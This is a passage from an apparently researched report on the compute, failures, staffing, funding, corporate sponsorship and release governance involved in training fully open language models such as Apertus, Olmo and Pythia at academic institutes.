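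The first four rows use $2.74 per GPU-hour. The rows for the two Olmicro models use $3.68, the rate that SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists for the B200, which is similar to the B300 but probably a little cheaper.

Rental prices can change a lot between a grant application and the first day of training. SemiAnalysis' index for the H100 fell from $6.62 per GPU-hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025. Demand then picked up, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year contract rose from $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that chips for rent without a contract had sold out. That rise would have added $1.3 million to the cost of 2 million GPU-hours.

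Xu and colleagues estimate energy by assuming that each chip draws 560 watts. On that assumption, the logged training used about 1.1 gigawatt-hours and the whole allocation about 5. They estimate that pretraining Apertus 1.0 from scratch also took roughly 5 gigawatt-hours. So the upgrade's own pretraining used less than a quarter of that energy, but the whole upgrade project used about as much as the original pretraining.

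Small projects can have large overheads too. *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* (2026) reports the compute used by a project at Biohub, a non-profit biology institute. The project's records contained 309 training attempts, which used 17,506 GPU-hours. Runs that crashed or failed used a tenth of that. Some runs marked "finished" also stopped before reaching their goal, since the label only means that the logging software shut down properly. Making predictions with the models used another 5,585 GPU-hours. Few papers report any of this, so budgets based on published figures for training compute will tend to be too low.

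### What slows a run on a shared machine

Alps serves many scientific projects at once, so the Apertus team could not train the 70B model in one uninterrupted run. The main stages ran as 101 separate jobs, averaging about seven hours each. Some jobs ended because their reserved time ran out, and others because something broke.

The log does not separate the two, but a larger run gives a rough idea. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an operations study of a training run on 504 GPUs, cites another run on about 16,000 GPUs that had 419 interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, the 70B run, which used 2,048 chips, would have had about one interruption a day. Failed hardware therefore probably caused only a minority of the breaks.

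The Apertus team's reservation at CSCS grew from about 150 nodes to 600 as training got under way. In the middle of the project, another group needed the whole machine for about two weeks, and Apertus could train only at night and at weekends, on schedules that changed at short notice. CSCS also upgraded the operating system and the GPU driver during the project. After one software update, the nodes in multi-node jobs could no longer connect to each other. The team then packed more of the network software into its own container, a sealed bundle of programs that later upgrades were less likely to disrupt.

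The team also faced competition for compute within the consortium, and stopped the 70B run at half the intended number of tokens to free the nodes for the next Apertus model. By then, the 70B model had seen less image and audio data than the 8B model, and it scores lower on several image and audio tests. Xu and colleagues think that a learning rate inherited from version 1.0, which limited how fast the weights could change, also contributed to the lower scores.

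**Failed nodes.** The GPUs in a training run must exchange results before any of them can continue, so one broken GPU stops the whole job. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes the training of a 65-billion-parameter model on 480 GPUs, during which hardware failed almost every week. The team kept four spare nodes beside the 60 in use. When a node failed, they swapped in a spare and restarted from the latest checkpoint. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained Salamandra on a cluster so new that it had not yet opened to ordinary users, which made faulty GPUs more likely. According to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), someone had to submit a new job by hand after every interruption, unless the team had already queued one to start automatically.

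A node that fails without stopping is more dangerous. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (2026) describes nodes on an American supercomputer that kept running but produced values that were not valid numbers. Unless someone notices, these values spread through the weights and into the saved checkpoints, and restarting from the latest checkpoint no longer helps. The team's software checks every chip for invalid values, ends the job when it finds one, and relaunches it on a spare node.

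CSCS developed a test of each node's GPUs and network connections, which ran at the start of the Apertus jobs. Such a test is useful but cannot catch most failures. In *L4* (2025), a study of failed training jobs, 74.1% of the failures occurred after training had started.

**Storage.** Preparing the images and audio took much more space than the project had been allocated, so the team had to delete old files and obtain a larger quota before training began. During training, checkpoints took up the most space. A full checkpoint of the 70B model is about 1.2 terabytes. Roughly 90% of that is optimiser state, which the software needs to resume training exactly. Without the optimiser state, a checkpoint is 132 gigabytes, so a hundred would need about 13 terabytes instead of 120.

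The team kept the optimiser state only at the end of each phase. This is a sensible way to keep the other checkpoints smaller, but outsiders who can study those checkpoints cannot resume training from them exactly. An institute building a suite for research on training may prefer to save fewer checkpoints and keep them complete.

A training run needs fast access to storage as well as enough space. In the 504-GPU run, restarts loaded checkpoints at an average of 21.5% of the storage system's maximum reading speed, and saving reached 16.0% of the maximum writing speed. Requests were queuing on the shared path between the GPUs and the disks, so a faster network link alone would not have solved the problem. Ai2 had to compete with fewer other users. Its *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a 1,024-GPU cluster in Texas that a cloud company ran for the institute. The cluster had its own petabyte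 of fast storage and another five petabytes of ordinary disk.

Many public image datasets contain only links, so users have to download each image from the website that hosts it. The Apertus team did this from the Alps supercomputer, at a scale resembling a search engine's crawl of the web. A few links led to sites on security blacklists, which first triggered a series of alerts from CSCS's monitoring system. The download software kept retrying the blocked sites, and internet providers eventually blacklisted the IP address it was using. Every other project on Alps used the same address, so unrelated scientists risked losing access to parts of the internet.

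The team first filtered the links against a single widely used list of bad sites. This was not enough, so the team paused the downloads while it built a better filter with CSCS's network and security staff. The new filter checked every download against several regularly updated lists and blocked fewer than 0.01% of them in the first full run. An institute could avoid these problems by building the better filter first, or by collecting data from a separate machine with its own address.

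The discarded 8B run failed because of mistakes in its settings and data, not because of the machine. The team had doubled the learning rate because the higher rate worked better in small trial runs, but that result did not carry over. The training text was also spread across personal directories with no master list, and the launch scripts missed the best English web text, the mathematics and the code. No error message appeared. The team noticed because the model did worse on language tests, and its scores did not recover even after its text prediction had.

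Other faults were just as quiet, and each showed itself in its own way.

| Cause | How it showed itself | What the team did |
|---|---|---|
| A limit in the network software | Training on 256 nodes slowed about tenfold, but only after a restart from a checkpoint | CSCS engineers traced the limit and changed the setting for all users |
| Backups of the disks that held the training data | Training speed went up and down | Moved the data to fast storage without backups |
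| Large files kept on too few storage servers | A few servers became overloaded when 512 nodes started together | Spread each file across more servers |
| Automatic deletion of old files on temporary storage | Parts of the prepared text disappeared in mid-project | Rebuilt them with the original scripts |
| A conversion program that dropped a setting | Converted checkpoints scored worse than the originals | Treated part of the apparent decline as a conversion fault |

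### The team

Xu and colleagues list 23 people in the core team of Apertus 1.5, all from ETH Zurich or EPFL, along with 94 contributors, 11 advisers and 3 leads. They do not report how much time each person gave, but many of the 94 presumably fitted the work around other jobs or studies. Olmo 3 has more than 60 authors, 30 of whom Ai2 marks as core contributors. Both projects relied on a core of some 20 to 30 people, with others helping on particular parts.

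Data work starts first and perhaps needs the most discipline. Someone has to choose the datasets, record where each came from, remove what the institute is not allowed or does not want to use, and convert the rest into tokens. The scattered files behind the discarded 8B run suggest that one person should be responsible for the master list, however many people collect text. That person should also check samples by eye. The Apertus team found that some of its image captions contained fragments of the instructions given to the AI model that wrote them, which its automatic checks had missed.

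Training systems engineers keep the run going and speed it up. They need to know the particular machine, which is why 14 of the 94 Apertus contributors came from the supercomputing centre. Without them, a fault such as the tenfold slowdown could have delayed training by weeks. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), written by engineers about the first version of Apertus, credits the core scientific work to their colleagues elsewhere in the Swiss AI Initiative. A university that trains on a national machine should ask early whether the centre will contribute staff as well as chips.

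Post-training calls for different people, because it involves many short runs instead of one long one. Ai2 says the theory is less developed, so its staff had to search for good settings by experiment. In the first step, they trained four versions of the 32-billion-parameter model side by side, on 256 GPUs each, for 36 hours. That used about 37,000 GPU-hours, and the team then spent another half-day evaluating, merging and confirming checkpoints. A later step, reinforcement learning, has the model generate answers and rewards the good ones. It took about five days, at least one of which went to stability problems.

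Evaluators work throughout the project because somebody has to judge whether each checkpoint is better than the last. For Apertus 1.5, evaluators ran roughly 65 automatic compatibility checks on every release candidate. People also tried the models by hand and found that they sometimes claimed to come from another company, which the benchmarks had not shown. The team recruited bilingual raters from the authors and their acquaintances to judge translations. This is cheap but would be harder for a team whose members speak fewer languages.

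Legal and outreach roles are easy to forget in a computing plan. On Apertus, the legal work included a spreadsheet with the version and licence of every dataset, the terms of use, a privacy policy and two documents written with European rules in mind. The outreach staff connected the developers with outside engineers. A month before the release, 15 organisations with about 50 engineers and experts tried the weights on their own systems. One found a faulty setting that let the 70B model make up the result of a tool call, such as a search or a calculation. The consortium corrected the setting before publication.

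An institute's total headcount is a poor guide to how many people a model needs. Ai2 had roughly 200 staff when its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, stepped down, according to GeekWire, but they also work on climate, conservation and robotics. BigScience drew on more than 1,000 researchers, mostly volunteers, to make BLOOM, which it trained on only 384 GPUs. Volunteers are well suited to work that divides into many parts, such as checking text in dozens of languages, but less suited to jobs in which one person must answer an alarm at night or stay for a year. Paid staff can leave too, often for companies, so at least two people should understand each essential part of the system.

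### What most researchers have

Very few academic groups have close to 2,048 chips. In April 2024 Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions, and a typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. About 85% had no budget for renting chips in the cloud, and 41% said their institution's cluster could not run one job across several nodes, which rules out large models no matter how long a researcher waits. One respondent reported waiting two to three days for GPUs. Only 17% reported pretraining models with fewer than 1 billion parameters.

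The percentages are rough because the sample was small and recruited by word of mouth and social media. Most respondents were PhD students describing what was available for one project, and a university as a whole will have more. The survey is also more than two years old. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) still uses GPU and cloud budget figures that match the survey's, which suggests that better ones are scarce.

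*Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research*, a workshop report for the US National Science Foundation (2024), describes researchers who test ideas on a single GPU and then move to a handful of shared eight-GPU machines. One participant got most of his group's GPUs through companies, including $70,000 of credits from Oracle. Australian universities had an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active research computing users in 2024, or about one for every three users, according to *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025).

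Public supercomputers could fill the gap, but access to them is uneven. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that between 2014 and 2023 researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up about 71% of the users of national computing resources and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Switzerland is unusual. One respondent to the 2024 survey by Khandelwal and colleagues said that Swiss universities would soon share a large pool of H100-class chips, and the survey team confirmed the number as 10,000.

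### Cheaper choices

An institute that cannot get a large compute allocation can still release a useful suite of small models. Training such a suite is the cheapest way to control the whole process from the first token. The largest Olmicro model costs about as much to train as a junior researcher's annual salary. A group with four A100 chips could train the 1-billion-parameter Pythia in 18 days. The 6.9-billion-parameter version would take 170 days on the same machine, or 32 days on eight H100s.

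Lessons from small models may not hold for larger ones. Ai2 worked out the recipe for Olmo 3 on models of up to 7 billion parameters and quickly moved it to 32 billion. But the doubled learning rate that looked best in the Swiss team's small trials failed on their 8-billion-parameter model. Small models also score no better than chance on many tests of mathematics and code, so researchers cannot tell a good dataset from a bad one by counting right answers. Ai2 instead measures how much probability the model gives to the text of the correct answer, which improves well before the model can produce that answer.

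Continuing to train an existing model avoids most of the computing that pretraining a new one would need. The extra 2 trillion tokens for Apertus 1.5 70B took 13% as much computing as the original training, and added image and audio input and a context window four times as long. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining so that the model settles, and raising it again for new training temporarily weakens the model's existing abilities. The 8B model lost about two points on general language tests in the first stage and regained them in the second. An institute that expects to extend its model should therefore keep a complete checkpoint, including the optimiser state, from before the learning rate falls. The Swiss team used such a checkpoint of version 1.0 to choose the learning rate for the 70B model, and got a reliable result within tens of billions of tokens.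 At the speed of that run, every 20 billion tokens took about 8,000 GPU-hours.

Post-training alone takes even less compute. After releasing Olmo 3, Ai2 continued its reinforcement learning for 21 days on 224 GPUs, about 113,000 GPU-hours, and published the result as Olmo 3.1. The model gained more than 5 points on a competition mathematics test and more than 20 on an instruction-following test. A university could do something similar on a smaller model with far fewer GPUs.

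The choice of starting model then matters more than the budget. An institute that starts with Olmo or Apertus can publish everything that went into the result. Starting with a stronger open-weight model from a company may give users better answers, but the release can never be fully open because the institute doesn't have the original training data.

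## Finding money and working with companies

The 9 million GPU-hours allocated to Apertus 1.5 would have cost at least $25 million to rent, but an institute cannot pay engineers with computing time. Most institutes therefore combine several kinds of support.

| Source | What it provides | How long it tends to last | What the payer wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Money for salaries, chips and running costs | As long as the donor's priorities hold | Progress on the donor's causes |
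| Competitive public grant | Money and sometimes equipment for a defined project | Three to five years | The promised research, with a national benefit |
| National supercomputer | Computing time and help from the centre's engineers | Months to a few years, with renewals | Good science from a shared machine |
| Direct state funding | Money, jobs and computing | As long as the government's policy | National standing, local skills, less reliance on foreign suppliers |
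| Company support | Chips, cloud credits, engineers, sometimes cash | One project or a few years | Demand for its products, recruits, useful models |
| Donated compute | Spare machine time | Weeks or months, often without a promise of more | Publicity, feedback, a test of its machines |

Philanthropy gives an institute the most freedom. AI2 Incubator's *Our Core Team* puts Ai2's funding from Paul Allen's estate and other major donors at more than $100 million a year. That figure is rough, since it comes from a start-up programme advertising its links to the institute. Ai2 has also earned money from companies it helped to start, such as Xnor.ai, which Apple bought in 2020 for an estimated $200 million, but an institute can't budget for a sale like that.

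A public grant ties the money to a proposal, which is awkward in a field where a five-year plan quickly becomes outdated. The grant also has to cover exploratory work, which Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates makes up 82% of a training effort in some cases.

Time on a national supercomputer is the cheapest way for a public consortium to train a large model, and CSCS gave the Apertus team skilled engineers as well as chips. Salaries have to be funded separately. The ETH Board, which oversees the Swiss federal institutes of technology, is helping to finance the wider Swiss AI Initiative from 2025 to 2028. A training allocation usually doesn't cover running the finished model for the public either.

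Direct state funding can pay for both chips and salaries, which lets Abu Dhabi's institutes train models that most universities could not. The terms of release depend partly on what the government hopes to gain. In May 2023, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) published Falcon 40B under a licence that required commercial users to pay 10% of their revenue from the model above $1 million. About a week later, it switched to the Apache licence, which allows free commercial use.

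EleutherAI started with almost no money and relied on donated compute. Google lent it the chips for GPT-J through a research programme that expects participants to publish their results. CoreWeave, then a little-known cloud company, provided the GPUs for GPT-NeoX. GooseAI, a paid service that ran on CoreWeave's machines, offered the model about a week before anyone could download the weights. That week of early access seems a small concession in return for the GPUs to train a 20-billion-parameter model. But donors can run out of money too. Stability AI, which supplied the computing for Pythia, was in financial trouble within a year of Pythia's release.

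### Ai2's funding and staff losses

Ai2 has plenty of money but has still lost people who build its models. Paul Allen's company Vulcan paid for most of its work at first, and his estate later took over. According to GeekWire, most of its funding now comes from the Fund for Science and Technology. Allen left instructions for this $3.1 billion foundation, which launched publicly in August 2025.

That same month, Ai2 won its largest known outside award, with $75 million from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and $77 million from NVIDIA (Ai2, 2025). The five-year project, Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI), is meant to produce fully open models for scientific research. It also supports the University of Washington and universities in Hawaii, New Hampshire and New Mexico. The NSF's part is a cooperative agreement, a form of award in which the agency stays closely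 involved in the work. Ai2's announcement does not divide NVIDIA's share into cash and equipment.

The award averages about $30 million a year, so it could not replace the philanthropy if the incubator's figure is even roughly right.

On 12 March 2026, Ai2 announced that its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, was leaving after two and a half years. The chief operating officer, Sophie Lebrecht, left too. Board chair Bill Hilf told GeekWire that he and Farhadi had discussed the change for about six months. Farhadi wanted to research the largest models, on which companies spend billions of dollars a year in computing.

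Hilf argued that a non-profit would struggle to pay for extreme-scale open model research. He called the cost "extraordinary" and said the board had to weigh whether trying to keep pace was the best use of philanthropic money. He also said that Ai2 would continue with Olmo, alongside its work on climate, conservation and health, and that its 2026 programmes were already fully funded.

His argument is convincing for models that compete with the best closed ones, but much less so for models the size of Olmo 3. Final training of the 32-billion-parameter version would have cost about $3.8 million at late-2026 rental prices. If that was only 18% of the effort, as Ai2 estimates for some cases, computing for the whole project would have cost about $21 million, not including salaries. OMAI provides more than that in an average year.

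Nathan Lambert, who led Olmo's post-training, makes a different case for such models in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*. He concedes that Ai2's models were far from the frontier, even for their size. He values them mainly as research infrastructure, because a public recipe lets many outsiders investigate questions about training that Ai2 could never answer alone. On this view, a funder should judge Olmo by the research it makes possible, and a model can be worth funding even if it doesn't match Claude or Kimi.

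Later in March, GeekWire reported that Microsoft was hiring Farhadi, Lebrecht and two research leaders, Hanna Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna. Hajishirzi co-led Olmo and was one of the lead scientists on the OMAI award. Krishna had led development of Molmo, Ai2's family of models that handle images as well as text. Farhadi, Hajishirzi and Krishna would keep their professorships at the University of Washington.

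In the same report, GeekWire said that funding had contributed to the departures. Unnamed people with knowledge of the situation told GeekWire that the Fund for Science and Technology was moving from an overall annual payment to funding based on proposals from Ai2. They expected future money to favour practical uses of AI over building open foundation models, the general models that others adapt.

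A spokesperson for the fund neither confirmed nor denied the new process, replying that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that the fund was still developing its broader strategies. By May, GeekWire was describing the move to proposals as having already happened, but the unnamed sources are still the only evidence that the fund prefers applied work. Such a preference would be compatible with openness. Allen Institute's *New AI BioDesign accelerator combines experimental biology and artificial intelligence* describes a fund-supported project that will build open models for designing biological systems.

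The losses were larger than the first reports suggested. By May, at least ten former Ai2 employees had joined Microsoft, including Luca Soldaini, Kyle Lo, Dirk Groeneveld, Pete Walsh, Matt Jordan and Jake Poznanski. GeekWire said the group included the core of the Olmo team. Ai2 called it "a small number of departures", which is fair as a share of some 200 staff but misleading about the importance of the people who left. Microsoft also offered far more computing power, so outsiders cannot tell how many would have stayed if the funding had not changed.

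### After the departures

On 7 May, Ai2 announced that the first OMAI cluster was running. According to GeekWire, the cluster is outside Austin, Texas, and Cirrascale, a cloud company, manages it. Noah Smith, the project's lead scientist, was still at Ai2, and Iz Beltagy, a member of the original Olmo team, had returned to lead Olmo research. Ai2 says the award has already helped produce several results, including a model that understands video.

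Ai2 still had to rebuild. Its interim chief executive, Peter Clark, promised to keep working on open models and listed research tools, robotics and environmental science as other priorities (Ai2, 2026). Lambert left in June and wrote that publicly documented post-training recipes were about as far behind the companies' methods as they had ever been, and were falling further behind. He now runs Trillium Labs, a non-profit for open AI research, according to Interconnects' *Breaking down the latest AI news with real-world frontier model experience*.

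Ai2 kept releasing models, but most were specialised or small. MolmoAct 2, for controlling robots, came out on 5 May, and Ai2 counted more than 400,000 downloads of the model and its related files within about a month. OlmoEarth v1.3, for satellite data, followed in October, and Ai2 released ToyBlocks, a simulator for robot learning, in November. On 30 November it released the Olmicro suite, the first of four releases planned over a week. A day later, Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* presented the second, a 4-billion-parameter research agent trained entirely in simulated search environments.

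None of the headlines in Ai2's *Newsletter archive* from April to November 2026 announces a new large Olmo model. That is consistent with the reported preference for applied work, but also with a team that had lost its most experienced model builders and was waiting for a new cluster. It is too early to tell which explanation matters more.

Ai2 does not appear to have named a permanent chief executive. AI Engineer's *Open AI research and independent AI publishing*, which cites a download count from August 2026, still lists Clark as interim chief executive.

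Ai2 has also looked for other partners. In November, Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, agreed to fund a three-year project to turn a Google weather model, NeuralGCM, into an open tool for projecting the climate decades ahead. Bishop (2026), in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*, puts the support at about $5 million plus $1.8 million in cloud credits. Ai2's job advertisement, *Lead Partnerships Manager, Development and Innovation*, describes a "reinvigorated partnerships function" and offers a base salary of $166,000 to $250,000. A small institute may not be able to spend that much on a salary for someone to look for funding.

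### What companies get in return

NVIDIA benefits from free models because people need chips to run and adapt them. When the company released one of its own in August 2026, Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said that free AI means more demand for chips, according to the headline of International Business Times' *Nvidia Unveils New Open-Source AI Model* (2026). In the longer term, Lambert (2026) argues in *Open-source AI without Jensen*, a few large AI companies could design their own chips and cut into NVIDIA's profits if they came to dominate the market. Open models help to keep many smaller customers in business.

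Companies also get recruits whose work they can inspect before making an offer. Someone who has trained a fully open model has a public record of code, data decisions and mistakes, which employees of closed laboratories can rarely show. Microsoft's hiring suggests that this record is valuable. Openness helps institutes attract researchers, but it also makes those researchers easier for companies to poach.

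Companies also get free components from open releases. AMD pretrained Instella mostly on text that Ai2 had collected. Ai2's Tülu 3 project named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and published a recipe for it. Many companies now use this method, which trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics. Companies benefit from outside scrutiny as well, because when researchers find a fault in an open dataset, such as the test puzzles in Olmo 3's post-training data, every other user of the data can fix it.

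Supporting openness can also help a company politically. Lichtenberg (2026) reports that NVIDIA, Microsoft and Palantir were among 25 companies that signed a July 2026 letter urging the US government to preserve open-weight models. Microsoft signed it a few months after hiring much of the Olmo team to develop its own models.

Companies can give institutes equipment they could not otherwise afford and help from engineers who know it well. The Google grant also gives Ai2 technical support from the group that built NeuralGCM, and that support may be worth more than the credits. A university that had only the published weights would have to work out the reasons for many design choices itself.

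### How a company could shape the research

A chip maker can influence research by choosing what to pay for, though it has little reason to forbid a paper. If one company provides all the free machines, staff will write software for those machines and rarely test it on others. Projects that need many chips may also get support more easily than work on small datasets or human evaluation. NVIDIA is also a competitor. Its *The Future of AI Is Open and Proprietary* calls the company the largest organisation on Hugging Face, with nearly 4,000 team members. An institute might hesitate to publish a harsh comparison with a sponsor's model.

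There is little sign of such pressure in Ai2's public record so far. Olmo Hybrid, an early result of the OMAI project, in some cases matched earlier models after training on about half as much data. A company that wanted only to sell more chips for each model would probably not choose that project, although cheaper training could also lead more people to train models. The Google project builds on a Google model, but Ai2 plans to make the model run better on widely used GPUs, which should make it less dependent on Google's own chips.

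The clearest reported pressure on Ai2's agenda came from its philanthropic backer, so replacing corporate money with a donor's would not have made the institute independent. Several funders with different interests probably protect its independence better than one generous funder, corporate or philanthropic, because staff can take a project that one funder dislikes to another.

The more immediate danger with companies is that their support will end. Lambert wrote in November 2026, after Huang's resignation, that NVIDIA still had a financial interest in open models but that Huang's generous funding would "very likely dry up". Lambert now runs a non-profit in the same field, and he gives no figures for this forecast. But companies do change course. VentureBeat describes Meta, once the best-known publisher of open weights, as having retreated from the most advanced open models after a mixed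 reception for Llama 4 in April 2025.

OMAI is better protected than a yearly gift because half the money is public and the first machines are already running. But an institute that loses a sponsor can keep using its chips only if it can still pay for electricity, management and staff.

More money would not necessarily solve the staffing problem either. Lambert quotes Dylan Patel, the head of SemiAnalysis, who says that the main shortage in American open models is talent, and that some companies have outspent the leading Chinese laboratories and still fallen behind them. An institute that is given many chips but cannot keep experienced engineers may have the same problem on a smaller scale.

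A contract can deal with some of these risks before work starts.

| Risk | Useful term |
|---|---|
| The sponsor delays or blocks a paper | The institute may publish without approval; the sponsor has 30 to 60 days to point out confidential information or file a patent |
| The sponsor claims the model | The institute owns the weights, checkpoints and data it creates; the sponsor gets a non-exclusive licence |
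| Support stops during training | The machines stay, or the sponsor gives enough notice to finish the run and copy the files |
| The work runs only on the sponsor's products | Staff may use other chips and clouds, and the budget covers moving the data |
| The sponsor wants early access | The contract sets a short, public limit, and safety tests come first |
| The funder requires full release | The institute may delay or withhold weights if tests find a serious risk of misuse |

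The last term, a promise to publish everything, could force an institute to choose between an unsafe release and a breach of contract if a model turns out to be dangerous. Institutes can easily overlook this term because it seems only to protect openness.

American universities have a legal reason to insist on the first term. US export controls exempt most basic research that scientists are free to publish, and a project can lose that exemption if the university accepts a sponsor's veto over publication. A short review for confidential information usually doesn't affect the exemption.

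Ai2's announcements of the NVIDIA and Google funding describe plans for open release but don't quote any contract terms. Outsiders therefore have to judge the agreements by what Ai2 publishes over the next few years. Institutes could help by publishing the contract clauses on ownership and publication, which need not reveal anything about a company's products.

### Consortia and companies founded from university models

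A consortium spreads cost and influence among many members. The OpenFold consortium began in 2022, when Mohammed AlQuraishi's group at Columbia University and several biotechnology companies wanted a version of AlphaFold that they could train and use commercially. The companies help pay for the work, and a non-profit foundation for scientific software hosts it. The companies compete to develop drugs but have little to gain from each building the same basic tool.

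OpenFold has stayed open, and the OpenFold3 preview came out under the Apache licence, but the most valuable later versions may not be public. A separate group of drug companies, including AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson, has been fine-tuning OpenFold3 on protein structures from their laboratories. Their software trains the model without pooling the companies' secret data. They share the improved model among themselves, while everyone else gets the base model. This is reasonable if the companies' money pays for the public version, but an academic group may fall behind the companies even though its work made their model possible.

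The AI Alliance, a network of more than 180 organisations, separates research from lobbying. In June 2025 it formed two linked non-profits, a research and education laboratory and a technology and advocacy association (AI Alliance, 2025). This makes it clearer which activity a donor is supporting, but it does not by itself stop members that fund both non-profits from influencing the laboratory.

Founding a company changes the incentives more. Zhipu, now also called Z.ai, grew out of a research group at Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2019. In 2022, the university and the company released GLM-130B, a model with 130 billion parameters, but people had to apply for the weights and could use them only for non-commercial research. In January 2024, Zhipu offered its new flagship, GLM-4, only through its own services, but in July 2025 it released the weights of GLM-4.5 under the MIT licence, which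 allows almost any use.

Zhipu releases its weights more freely now than in its early years, and it makes some of the strongest open-weight models. But it has not published the full training data, so scientists cannot use the models for the studies that Olmo and Pythia allow. Open licences also help Zhipu get the attention it needs from foreign developers, and it could go back to keeping its best models closed when openness stops being useful.

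Much of the method behind Stable Diffusion, an image generator, came from a group at LMU Munich. Stability AI supplied the computing for the model, whose weights came out in August 2022. Several of the researchers behind the model later founded Black Forest Labs. In August 2024 the company offered the strongest version of its first model, FLUX.1, only through an interface. It published a second version for non-commercial use and a faster, weaker one under the Apache licence.

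A university can't control what its former staff release years later, but it can decide how others may use the work they did there. If it has already published the weights, data and code under a permanent licence, a new company can build on them and everyone else can still use them. This is harder to arrange once investors are involved, so the university should decide who owns the model before the researchers start a company.

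## Settling who decides, which data may be used and which licence applies

If an institute's contracts let it choose whether to release a model, someone still has to decide. Most universities have not made anyone responsible for this decision.

An ethics board, which American universities call an institutional review board, reviews research on people. US rules define this as research in which scientists interact with living individuals or use identifiable private information about them, so training a model on public web pages usually needs no approval. When a board does review a project, it is supposed to ignore the possible long-range effects of applying what the research discovers. This stops boards from blocking a study because they dislike where its results might lead, but it also stops them from considering most of the harm that strangers could do with downloaded weights.

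A technology-transfer office manages the university's intellectual property. It can stop a release, because only the owner of a model can license it, and a research group should contact the office early if a student, a visitor or a company employee wrote part of the code. The office will check who owns the work, what the sponsors were promised and whether to file a patent first, but it has no particular reason to ask whether the model could help someone write malware. Data-protection and export-control officers each review another part of the release, so all of them can approve it without anyone having considered the release as a whole.

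### Who can stop a release

In the simplest arrangement, the people who built the model decide. EleutherAI released GPT-J and GPT-NeoX while it was still a volunteer group with no parent institution that could have refused. Deciding this way is quick, and the builders know the model best. But they have spent months on it and will get the credit for publishing it, so they are poor judges of the evidence for withholding it.

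BigScience, the workshop behind BLOOM, wrote an ethical charter before it trained the model. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022), in *BigScience*, describe how members drafted it in live meetings and written comments. More people took part once there was a first draft. The project adopted the final version through a questionnaire, which reached members who had no time for the debates but left less room to discuss individual points. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the charter's values, including openness, inclusivity and responsibility, guided choices about data, engineering and evaluation.

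The charter gave no one the power to say no. BigScience had 30 working groups and made decisions by consensus, but its time on the supercomputer was limited. When a deadline approached, Hugging Face often had to assign its own staff. The project also never became a legal entity. Akiki and colleagues think this helped volunteers from companies, who could join without much oversight from their employers, but it meant that BigScience could not pay anyone. Presumably there was also no obvious party to sue a user who broke the model's licence.

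The Apertus charter sets out principles for how the models should behave, but it doesn't settle whether to publish the models. Xu and colleagues used it in a separate training stage for the 8-billion-parameter model, but not for the 70-billion-parameter model. They also published the method, so a user who disagrees with a principle can change it and retrain.

Internal reviewers have real power only if they control something the project needs. At Stanford, researchers cannot receive certain AI grants until the Ethics and Society Review Board has reviewed their proposals. The board reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, and 58% of the researchers surveyed felt that it had influenced the design of their project. But this review happens before anyone knows what the finished model will be able to do. An institute could add a similar check before release by giving reviewers joint control of the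 account that publishes the model files.

Other researchers at Stanford wanted outsiders to be involved. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, argued that developers should not each set their own release policy, because one unsafe release could harm everyone and because developers would otherwise have to rediscover the same risks. They proposed a review board with members from universities, companies and civil society. It would work as follows:

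1. A developer announces which models it is willing to share and what research it would like to see.
2. A researcher sends a proposal of two or three pages, giving the goals, the access needed and a plan for managing the risks.
3. At least three board members, including the developer, review it, and the chairs recommend approval, rejection or delay.
4. The developer makes the final decision, and the public can see if it departs from the recommendation.

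The board does not appear to have ever started work, and its design suits published weights poorly. It was meant to judge one researcher's request at a time, but anyone can download public weights without applying. Leaving the final decision to the developer is also riskier when the decision can't be reversed. An institute could still borrow part of the idea by asking two or three outsiders to read the test results and publish their advice before the weights go online.

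Whoever decides should write down in advance which test results would stop the release, because a team that has just finished a model will be tempted to explain bad results away. In a consortium, any partner with a copy of the weights can publish them, so the partners should agree before training on who may hold the files and whether a release needs unanimous or majority consent.

### What conferences ask about safeguards

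Peer review provides only a weak check. NeurIPS rejects any 2026 submission that lacks the conference's checklist, which includes a question about safeguards for releasing data or models with "a high risk for misuse", such as pretrained language models. The suggested safeguards are usage guidelines, access restrictions and safety filters. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable and justify the answer in a sentence or two, but a "no" is not in itself a reason for rejection. NeurIPS acknowledges that effective safeguards are hard to provide and asks authors to make a good-faith effort.

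The conference's code of ethics is firmer. NeurIPS (2026) expects high-risk models to come with safeguards that allow controlled use, such as a code of conduct that users must accept. The organisers can reject a paper that violates the code of ethics, or revoke its publication. The code also asks authors to make weights and settings accessible so that outsiders can examine them, but it does not explain how to balance this access with controlled use. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for the main conferences on language technology, suggests only that authors consider citing earlier work on measures such as gated release.

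The checklist's timing is a bigger problem than its wording. Many teams put their weights online before any reviewer reads the paper, and a conference that withdraws the paper can't recall copies of the weights. An institute gets more from the checklist by answering its questions before releasing the weights.

### Clearing the sources

Institutes have to clear data before training a model, because deleting a file afterwards does not remove what the model has learned from it. EleutherAI's Pile, a collection published at the end of 2020, included data that had not been cleared. One part, Books3, contained the text of nearly 200,000 books. An independent developer, Shawn Presser, had compiled it from a copy of Bibliotik, a private site for sharing pirated books. EleutherAI named this source openly in its paper, but the books were under copyright, and whoever uploaded them had no right to permit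 their use.

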